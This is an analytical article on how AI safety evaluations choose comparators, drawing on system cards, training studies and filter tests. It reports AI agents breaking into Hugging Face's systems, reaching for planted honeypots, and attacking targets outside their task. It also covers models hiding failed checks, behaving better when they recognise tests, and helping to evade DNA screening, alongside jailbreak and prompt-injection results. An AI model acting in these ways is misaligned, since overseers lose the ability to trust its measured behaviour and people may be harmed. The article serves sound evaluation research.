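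For a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two models with a set-up similar to o4-mini's, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and mix of other post-training data. Safe-completion training differs from refusal training in both its examples and its reward, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

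Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained o3 with refusals and GPT-5 Thinking with safe completions, but the models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is more realistic but less controlled.

Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use (of unclear intent) or malicious. It also marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policies and rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged safety without seeing the policies.

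| Result | Matched pair, safe completions against refusals | Shipped pair, GPT-5 against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | 10 points higher |
| Answers that reviewers rated safe | 90% against 87% | 90% against 85% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found it more helpful | 53% against 30% | 56% against 32% |
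| Safety on 620 biology prompts | About the same | Substantially higher |

On malicious prompts, safe-completion training produced no clear gain in the matched pair, where everything else stayed the same. A reader who saw only the shipped models might credit the method with a 10-point improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it works especially well in stronger models. That may be right, but GPT-5's other differences could also explain the improvement, and telling which is correct would require a matched pair at GPT-5's scale.

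The evidence on helpfulness is stronger, because human reviewers favoured the new method by a wide margin in the matched pair. The automatic scores are harder to interpret. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model gained more than a point on the four-point scale, but a bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety education scores 2. A model can therefore gain a point by adding a warning to its refusals, which is close to what the method trains it to do. The average also covers only safe answers, so each model's score comes from a somewhat different set of responses.

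Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less severe. In the matched pair, reviewers gave a third fewer answers the lowest of four grades, "clearly unsafe". A binary harm rate would miss part of this benefit.

### Models that never read the dangerous text

O'Brien and colleagues applied the same design to pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained one model on the unfiltered data. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, or 8.42% of the main pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged, so it removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. To reach the same 550 billion tokens, the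 researchers repeated a little of the remaining data when training the filtered models.

The researchers measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, close to the score of about 50% at which they had stopped training their models. They therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

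On the harder version, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The difference between the two measures was clearer when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles was enough to make circuit breaking ineffective, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. This is good evidence that filtering had prevented the models from learning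 the knowledge, while circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage with the dangerous information needed to answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Because the runs differed only in filtering, the comparison shows that filtering caused the loss of knowledge. The effect on real misuse still depends on whether an attacker can find the missing text elsewhere.

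Matched runs can also show that a plausible measure fails. The researchers expected that teaching false biology would protect a model further, so they added altered scientific papers to the final stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

All of these models were small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, because a tendency does not depend on a small set of documents. When they attacked models from an earlier study that had filtered out harmful text in general, the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones.

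### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot reported a similar comparison for a far larger model in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and the company's Kimi blog describes the upgrade as K3 with substantially more post-training compute. Before the open release, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks and K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

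Moonshot also reported a score of 90.5%, which came from an unreleased version of K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had traced the model's hacking ability to two sources, security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The three scores give two very different results:

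effect of removing the data = 81.0 − 90.5 = −9.5 points

change since the previous release = 81.0 − 33.3 = +47.7 points

The rest of the upgrade raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the data cancelled about a sixth of that gain. Moonshot made the model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but K3.1 Pro was still much better at it than K3.

The scores may understate the effect of the removal, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of p per attempt would give a score of 1 − (1 − p)³. Scores of 90.5% and 81% would then correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how allowing several attempts can shrink the difference between two high scores.

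It is also unclear how closely the two versions matched. Maier points out that Moonshot disclosed neither its training data nor its compute. If the company replaced the security tasks with other work, or trained one version for longer, the 9.5 points would include the effect of that change.

Only Moonshot could run the comparison that measures its mitigation, because outsiders have only the released models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 41% to 64% on its Cyber Index, and from 58% to 95% on a test called CyberGym-E2E-AA. These results confirm that the new release is much better at hacking than K3, but they don't measure the mitigation's effect.

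### One model before and after training

A cheaper design tests a single model before and after safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this design for their anti-scheming training in September 2025. The training was meant to reduce covert actions, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve, for example by hiding a failed check from its user.

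The model before the extra training is a close match in most respects for the version tested afterwards, because the two share an architecture and all earlier training. But extra training can change a model's behaviour by itself, so this design also needs a control trained on benign data.

Extra training can also make a model better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models more often mention being tested after reinforcement learning, including training aimed only at capability. In one open model, extending reinforcement learning roughly doubled such remarks. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured rate of covert actions will fall even if its behaviour in real use stays the same.

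Let r be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises, and let the harm rates be h₁ in those scenarios and h₀ in the others. The measured rate is

H(test) = r × h₁ + (1 − r) × h₀

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test and acts covertly 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of the test scenarios before training, its measured rate is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. If training raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2%. The training appears to have removed three-quarters of the covert actions, but the rate in real use is still 10%, as long as the model does not mistake real work for a test.

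A matched run would not remove this problem if the safety training itself taught the model to recognise tests. The comparison would show that the training caused the fall from 8% to 2%, but not that the fall carries over to real use.

OpenAI and Apollo Research added or removed remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning and measured how often it then acted covertly. Reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement after anti-scheming training may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. It is uncertain how much, partly because the model may still recognize a test after the written remark is removed.

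Results for other models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one experiment in which stated awareness of a test raised the refusal rate of an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, and another in which it had little effect on open reasoning models. In a third study, models trained on documents about how evaluations work improved their safety scores without ever mentioning that they were being tested, so searching their reasoning for such remarks would have missed the effect.

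Unprompted mentions of being tested can become rarer even as models recognize more evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked after an interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied on those mentions would conclude that the confound had shrunk.

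Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognized a test without saying so. They trained an open Qwen model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it believed it was being tested, and to stop mentioning the test in words. Three families of detection methods, including ten simple classifiers called linear probes, failed to predict the symbol reliably. The result comes from one artificially trained model, but detection should have been fairly easy because that model relied on obvious cues.

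The size of the confound probably varies between tests. When told that it belonged to a fictional family of models that used the symbol, the Qwen model marked 99.7% of questions from the exam-style test MMLU but only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It also marked 14.8% of real user conversations, so a model can misclassify real use as testing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that different measures of test recognition were only weakly related. A developer who finds no increase on one measure therefore can't rule out an increase on another.

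More realistic prompts help, and the ChatGPT traffic in OpenAI's safe-completions study probably looked less like a test than an invented scenario does. Comparing harm only in scenarios that a model fails to recognise as tests can mislead, because a model that has become better at spotting tests will miss a different, perhaps more realistic, set of scenarios. The before and after rates would then come from different prompts.

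## The previous released version

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a model card, also called a system card, which reports the model's safety tests. These tests most often use the developer's previous release as the comparator. Because that model already exists, testing it costs far less than a matched run. Many users are also moving from the old model to the new one, so they want to know whether the change makes them safer.

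Comparing a model with its previous released version can't isolate the effect of one mitigation when the developer changes many other things between releases, as the rise in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score showed.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model mainly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in places with the older GPT-5.5.

### What changed between Sol and Astra

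OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement that preceded the card, describes changes at nearly every stage of development. OpenAI altered pretraining, graded the model more carefully during reinforcement learning and used new training techniques against jailbreaks. It also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and added monitoring that can stop an agent's unauthorised actions.

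Astra is also far more capable than Sol. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Greater capability can improve safety or weaken it, because a more capable model may be better both at seeing through a disguised request and at getting round a restriction.

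OpenAI believes Astra's high refusal rates on jailbreak tests result from its robustness training. That may be right, but only a matched run of Astra without this training could confirm it.

The card does isolate one measure, a written confirmation policy that tells an agent when to ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested both models with and without the policy in realistic workplace applications and counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data.

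| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points |
| With the policy (the default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points |
| Effect of the policy | 10.8 points | 0.4 points | |

For someone switching from Sol to Astra with the default settings, the relevant difference is 5.0 points. The 15.4-point difference measures how much the models themselves changed, for whatever reason. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would give 15.8 points, but this would credit Astra with a protection that also works on Sol. The policy's effect depends heavily on the model, since Astra rarely misbehaved even without it.

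The previous release can also change after its launch. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, a month before Astra came out. The comparison values in the Astra card may come from later versions of the older models, so they can differ from the figures OpenAI published when those models launched. OpenAI also warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores with those in earlier cards.

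Scores from two documents could also differ solely because the tests used different reasoning settings. OpenAI ran its safety tests for the August update at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, while several of the alignment results in the Astra card come from the maximum setting.

### Tests built from the old model's failures

Some of the tests in the Astra card are harder for the older models by design. One is a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI generated the prompts by instructing attacker models, including an automated attacker called GPT-Red, to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol are therefore expected.

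The Production Benchmarks have a similar origin. OpenAI introduced them because its older tests had become too easy to show further progress, and built them from conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use, focusing on cases its existing models handled badly. Astra did as well as Sol or better across these safety tests, but a new model that was no safer overall would also tend to do better than earlier models on cases chosen because those models had failed on them.

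Testing on prompts that the old model failed biases the comparison against it, for two reasons. First, some of its failures were due to chance, so it would do better if it answered the same prompts again. This effect is called regression to the mean. Second, other failures reflect weaknesses particular to the old model, which the new one may not share.

Suppose an old model and a new model are equally safe and face the same pool of 1,000 attack prompts. On 100 of the prompts, the old model has a 50% chance of giving a harmful answer and the new model a 10% chance. On another 100, the chances are reversed. Both models always refuse the remaining 800. Each model will give 60 harmful answers on average, a rate of 6%.

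The developer runs the old model once and keeps the 60 prompts it fails on. On average, 50 of these come from the first group and 10 from the second.

| Prompts | Harmful answers, old model | Harmful answers, new model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 60 (6%) |
| The selected 60, original answers | 60 (100%) | Not tested |
| The selected 60, fresh answers | 26 (43%) | 10 (17%) |

If the developer compared the old model's original answers with the new model's, harm would appear to fall from 100% to 17%. Collecting fresh answers from both models removes the part of this drop that is due to luck, but a gap of 26 points remains between two equally safe models. McNemar's test would probably find this gap significant, because the models do differ on these 60 prompts. A set built from the new model's failures would make the old model look safer, and a set with equal numbers of failures from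 each model would show no difference.

This problem affects how to read Astra's most striking jailbreak figure. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and Astra refused 91.5%, so the failure rate fell by 79%, from 41% to 8.5%. If OpenAI built this set the same way as the card's fixed set, selection could explain part of the difference, though we can't tell how much from the invented example.

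Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on another cybersecurity test in the card, which used production chats. OpenAI scored 97.0% of Astra's responses as safe, compared with 98.3% of Sol's. Astra may therefore be much harder to jailbreak with known techniques and still be slightly less safe in these conversations.

Fixing known failures is still worthwhile, since attackers can use a published jailbreak as soon as it appears. A test built from old failures can show that the developer fixed them, but not that the new model has fewer weaknesses in total. Attackers have had months to search the old model for weaknesses and hardly any time to search the new one.

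### Held-out and adaptive attackers

As one of the card's partial remedies, half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from a held-out attacker, which OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This guards against the new model doing well only because it trained on attacks like those in the test. It doesn't remove selection against the comparator, because the attackers were still instructed to jailbreak past models, and a prompt that is new to Astra can target a weakness of Sol.

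A second set of tests deals with selection more directly. Adaptive attackers talked with each model over several turns and changed their strategy based on its answers, so they could search for Astra's weaknesses as well as Sol's. OpenAI had held these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the fixed set provides. Some bias may remain, because the attackers came from OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises and may have learned strategies that suit older models.

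OpenAI reports these results by attack budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a 2% chance of getting unsafe help from an old model and a 0.2% chance from a new one. With a single attempt, the models pass 98% and 99.8% of the time, a difference of 1.8 points. With 50 attempts, they pass 36% and 90% of the time, a difference of 54 points. With 1,000 attempts, the old model almost always fails and the new one passes only about 14% of the time. A developer that reported a single budget could make the improvement look small or large, so it's better to publish the whole curve of pass rate against budget. Real attempts are not independent, and an adaptive attacker learns from each one, so the curve has to come from testing rather than a calculation like this one.

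### One improvement, measured in points and in failures

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI reports that models went from resisting 96.23% of its automated injections to resisting 99.79%, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction.

The reduction in failures is more informative for an agent that meets many attacks. If attacks on each model succeeded independently and at a constant rate, at least one of 100 attacks would succeed about 98% of the time with Sol and 19% of the time with Astra. With 1,000 attacks, the figure for Astra would be 88%, so such an agent can remain exposed despite the 18-fold reduction.

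Ratios also become unstable when failures are rare. One more failure per thousand attacks would reduce the 18-fold improvement to 12-fold, and one fewer would increase it to 34-fold. The gain in points would hardly change. A few scoring errors could shift the ratio just as much, so a developer that wants to report it needs a large sample and a very accurate judge.

The source of the attacks also matters. OpenAI used its GPT-Red approach both to train Astra against injections and to test it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, provided an outside check with 1,810 attacks from arenas it ran earlier in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If we again assume for simplicity that attempts are independent, the chance per attempt is about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a 3.5-fold reduction.

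Astra therefore improved on both tests, but much less on the attacks that did not come from OpenAI's own attacker. The two tests also covered different tasks, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not fully explain the difference. OpenAI says Astra had its safeguards enabled in the Gray Swan test. The comparison measures the change between products only if Sol's were enabled too.

### The honeypot test

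One of the card's comparisons uses a test that OpenAI built after an incident involving its earlier models. Agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. To test whether a model would do something similar, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden "flag" by exploiting a flaw, and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the task. The second flag was a honeypot, a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone.

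OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Sol tried to reach the honeypot in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The card gives a rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of cases, so having an easy alternative doesn't explain why it avoided the honeypot.

Both models ran without production safeguards. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The 56-point gap therefore measures how the models behave without those safeguards, and probably overstates the difference between the products customers used. OpenAI also chose the scenario because earlier models had failed in a similar one, and picked the tasks most likely to lead a model to cheat. The comparison is a good test of whether OpenAI had fixed a known problem, but a poor estimate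 of how much safer Astra is in general.

On September 9, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised its account of these tests. It said it had not built honeypot training environments to target this test or reproduce the incident, although Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that Astra applied what it had learned to an unfamiliar case. OpenAI added that the absence of failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

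The strength of a zero-failure result also depends on the number of runs. If a model has no failures in n independent runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Zero failures in 300 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% on that test, and would set no limit on the rate for a different test.

The UK AI Security Institute found failures in a different test, a set of simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real use, but they show that the zero result on the honeypot test does not hold for all unauthorised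 hacking.

OpenAI's most useful comparison of ordinary behaviour used tasks that were not chosen for their difficulty. Sol and Astra each continued 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, starting from the same point in each task, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%, or 0.07 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because McNemar's test would give a p-value of at most about 0.0002, however many tasks were flagged for both models.

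The monitor may still have missed a larger share of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's, since OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. To explain the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol. That seems like a large gap, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

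### When the choice of earlier version reverses the verdict

Developers now update their models so often that "the previous version" can mean several things. OpenAI launched GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, in August 2025 and updated it on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. It also gives both versions' scores on a set of difficult conversations.

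| Test | Safe, August 15 version | Safe, October 3 version | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% fall |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% fall |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% fall |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% fall |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% | 12% rise |

The two largest improvements came on the two new tests, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI created them for this update, built them around cases that existing models handled badly, and ran the August version on them retrospectively. Choosing cases this way probably made the gains over the August version look larger. But the update was also meant to improve behaviour in these areas, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, so some of the difference should be real. Comparing the two versions on conversations that weren't chosen for the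 August version's failures would help to show how much.

In November 2025, OpenAI replaced this model with GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version. OpenAI could accurately have announced an improvement or a regression, depending on which version of GPT-5 Instant it compared it with. For users about to switch, the October version was the right comparator because it was the one they had.

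The result also depended on the kind of test. Besides these fixed tests, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give some users one version and some the other. These suggested a slight improvement in mental health over the October version, with low statistical confidence. The companion model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test of emotional reliance, but the A/B test showed an improvement with high confidence.

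These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The fixed tests typically use very long conversations in which a past model has already behaved badly, so they measure how well a model recovers from a bad start. The A/B tests measure how often problems arise in actual use. Their conversations aren't selected in a way that disadvantages the old model, but they need many conversations because serious failures are rare. If the old model responds badly in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and an update halves that rate, a test with 100,000 conversations per version would produce about 10 bad responses from the old version and 5 from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

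The results for Astra also depend on which older model serves as the comparator. An appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Safe responses in cybersecurity production chats | 92.8% | 98.3% | 97.0% |

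On severe biology requests, Astra was safer than both older models. Sol had scored 1.5 points below GPT-5.5 on this test, so part of Astra's gain over Sol only made up for that drop. On the other two tests, Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and slightly worse than Sol. A developer that chose the comparator after seeing these scores could report improvement on every test. Naming the comparator before testing would prevent this, as would reporting all the recent versions, which OpenAI does here.

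Sometimes evaluators have to choose a comparator based on what they can access. Apollo Research could not see Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra's and GPT-5.5's reasoning mentioned being tested. At the same reasoning setting, the rates were 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. This is a fair comparison of those two models, but it can't show whether the increase happened with Astra or had already happened with Sol.

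### Finding regressions

The previous release is especially useful for detecting regressions. Selection against the old model generally makes the new one look better, so a new model that does worse anyway has probably regressed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers the successors to GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its statement that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding regressions in jailbreak resistance, and describes the problem as partly mitigated. Making a model refuse more can also make it refuse more harmless requests, so this kind of fix needs to be tested on those too.

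Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a slow decline in safety. If each of five releases is 1 point less safe than the last, developers can describe every model as about as safe as its predecessor, yet the fifth will be 5 points less safe than the model that preceded all five. Readers can't reliably detect this decline by combining the cards if the tests changed between releases. Developers could keep one old model and one fixed test as a long-term reference, though the test would need to be hard enough to stay informative. OpenAI, for example, dropped two of its prompt injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

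Equal scores may not mean equal risk. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects alignment to get harder and such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees similar scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, but a more capable model can do more damage each time it fails, so an unchanged failure rate could mean more harm.

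Outside testers found another regression in GPT-6.2 before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent is asked to evade the screening companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user could still apply that help to a harmful sequence.

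SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. With its filters off, the updated model refused every request. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Throughout the testing, the filters blocked every request to the versions with full production safeguards, so SecureBio would have missed the regression in the model's own refusals if it had tested only those versions.

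## The same service with its filter switched off

A developer can switch off a filter and leave everything else unchanged, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The result still depends on the service's other protections, because a filter reduces harm only when it blocks an attack that nothing else would have stopped.

### What one layer adds

In an invented example, a developer sends 1,000 attacks to a chatbot protected by refusal training and by a filter on incoming requests. The model alone would refuse 900 of the attacks and the filter alone would block 800. Both would catch 760 of the same attacks. Refusal training is therefore the only thing that stops 140 attacks, the filter is the only thing that stops 40, and 60 succeed.

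| Successful attacks | Filter off | Filter on | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 1,000 | 200 | 800 fewer (80%) |
| Refusal-trained model | 100 | 60 | 40 fewer (40%) |
| Effect of refusal training | 900 fewer (90%) | 140 fewer (70%) | |

The filter blocks the same 800 attacks in both rows, but with the refusal-trained model it prevents only 40 harmful answers, because the model would have refused the other 760 anyway. Those 40 prevented answers are the filter's marginal effect, meaning what it adds to the protection already in place.

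The order in which the developer adds the layers determines how much credit each one gets. Adding the filter first credits it with 800 attacks and refusal training with 140. Adding refusal training first credits it with 900 and the filter with 40. The total is 940 in both cases. Switching off the filter in the finished service also gives 40 for the filter, because it compares the same two systems as adding the filter last. Averaging each layer's credit over the two orders gives 420 for the filter and 520 for refusal training. These averages are called Shapley values in game theory, and neither is the effect of any change the developer could make.

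A developer deciding whether to keep paying for the filter needs the figure of 40. The figure of 800 is more relevant if attackers find a way to defeat the model's refusals altogether and the filter still recognises their requests. Publishing all four success counts would let readers work out either figure.

If the two layers failed independently, the filter would block 80% of the 100 attacks that get past the model, leaving 20 rather than 60. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ the correlation between the layers' failures. The share that gets past both is

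p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 1/3, this is 0.02 + 0.04, or 6%, so a moderate correlation triples the number of successful attacks. Some correlation is likely even between very different safeguards, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. In their experiments, the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded.

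The formula assumes that both layers receive the same prompt. In a real service the layers run one after another, so a layer that rewrites the prompt changes what the next layer receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separately measured rates of seven safeguards, they predicted that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. Developers therefore need to test the whole service with and without the layer they are evaluating.

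A filter's marginal effect can depend heavily on the model behind it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used harmful requests presented as images to test a filter that reads both text and images. In front of Qwen3-VL, an open model, the filter blocked 99 of 100 requests but reduced attack success only from 6% to zero, because the model refused most of them without the filter. In front of Pixtral-12B, which often answered such requests, the same filter cut attack success from 60% to 2%.

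Researchers often test defences on weakly protected models, which leaves more room for improvement. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 defences on Vicuna-7B, an older open model on which attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average without a defence. The same defences might add much less to a model with stronger refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed also used Vicuna, with good reason, because safeguards are hard to compare when attacks rarely succeed, but they repeated their tests on the more resistant Llama-2. One safeguard lowered attack success from 74% to 65% on Vicuna but did not lower it on Llama-2 when the researchers sent identical prompts with and without the safeguard.

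### Counting blocks

The hypothetical chatbot's log would list 800 blocked attacks. Presenting these as 800 harmful answers prevented would overstate the filter's marginal effect by a factor of 20.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the filter's refusals from the model's. They could count the filter's blocks exactly because it returned a fixed message each time. They tested the text filter WildGuard with two open models on disguised harmful requests. Of every 100 requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced 41 to 45% of the refusals. This share does not measure harm prevented. Compared with no defence, the filter lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points.

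The researchers then gave the filter the plain request behind each disguise, which a filter in real use never receives. It blocked 98 of 100 requests, and its apparent benefit over no defence rose to between 38 and 59 points. The comparator was the same in both tests, but the filtered system had information that the attacker would have hidden. An audit of other groups' evaluation code found that this mistake is easy to make, but found no published figure inflated by it.

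The total number of refusals can also hide a filter that does nothing. When harmful requests were presented as images, one service refused all 100 with a filter that reads images and 91 of 100 with a filter that reads only text. The image-reading filter blocked 99 of the requests. The text-only filter blocked none, so all 91 refusals came from the model.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which compares one of its models with and without filters. The filters are language models trained to screen requests and answers. Their training examples came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

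The main comparator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) with its usual refusal training but no filters. The researchers tested the model with and without the filters on jailbreak attempts seeking information about chemical weapons. The held-out part of the test had 5,681 attempts, built with techniques not used in the filters' training. The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without the filters to under 5% with them. The researchers chose the filters' blocking thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may make this result slightly too favourable.

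They had also discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. A helpful-only comparator would therefore have scored close to 100%, and refusal training stopped only about 14% of the attempts. The two layers could overlap on at most that 14%. The order of adding them could therefore change the filters' credit by at most about 14 points, compared with 76 points in the invented example.

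The filters' drawbacks were also measured against the bare model, this time on real Claude.ai conversations. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

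Sharma and colleagues also added the layers one at a time, using an earlier prototype of the filters and a sample of prompts from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

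The filters together lowered success by 13.5 points here and by more than 81 points in the main test, although the relative reductions are similar (96% and at least 94%). The output filter appears to account for just 1.5 of those 13.5 points, but the researchers added it last, so measuring its effect without the input filter would take another test.

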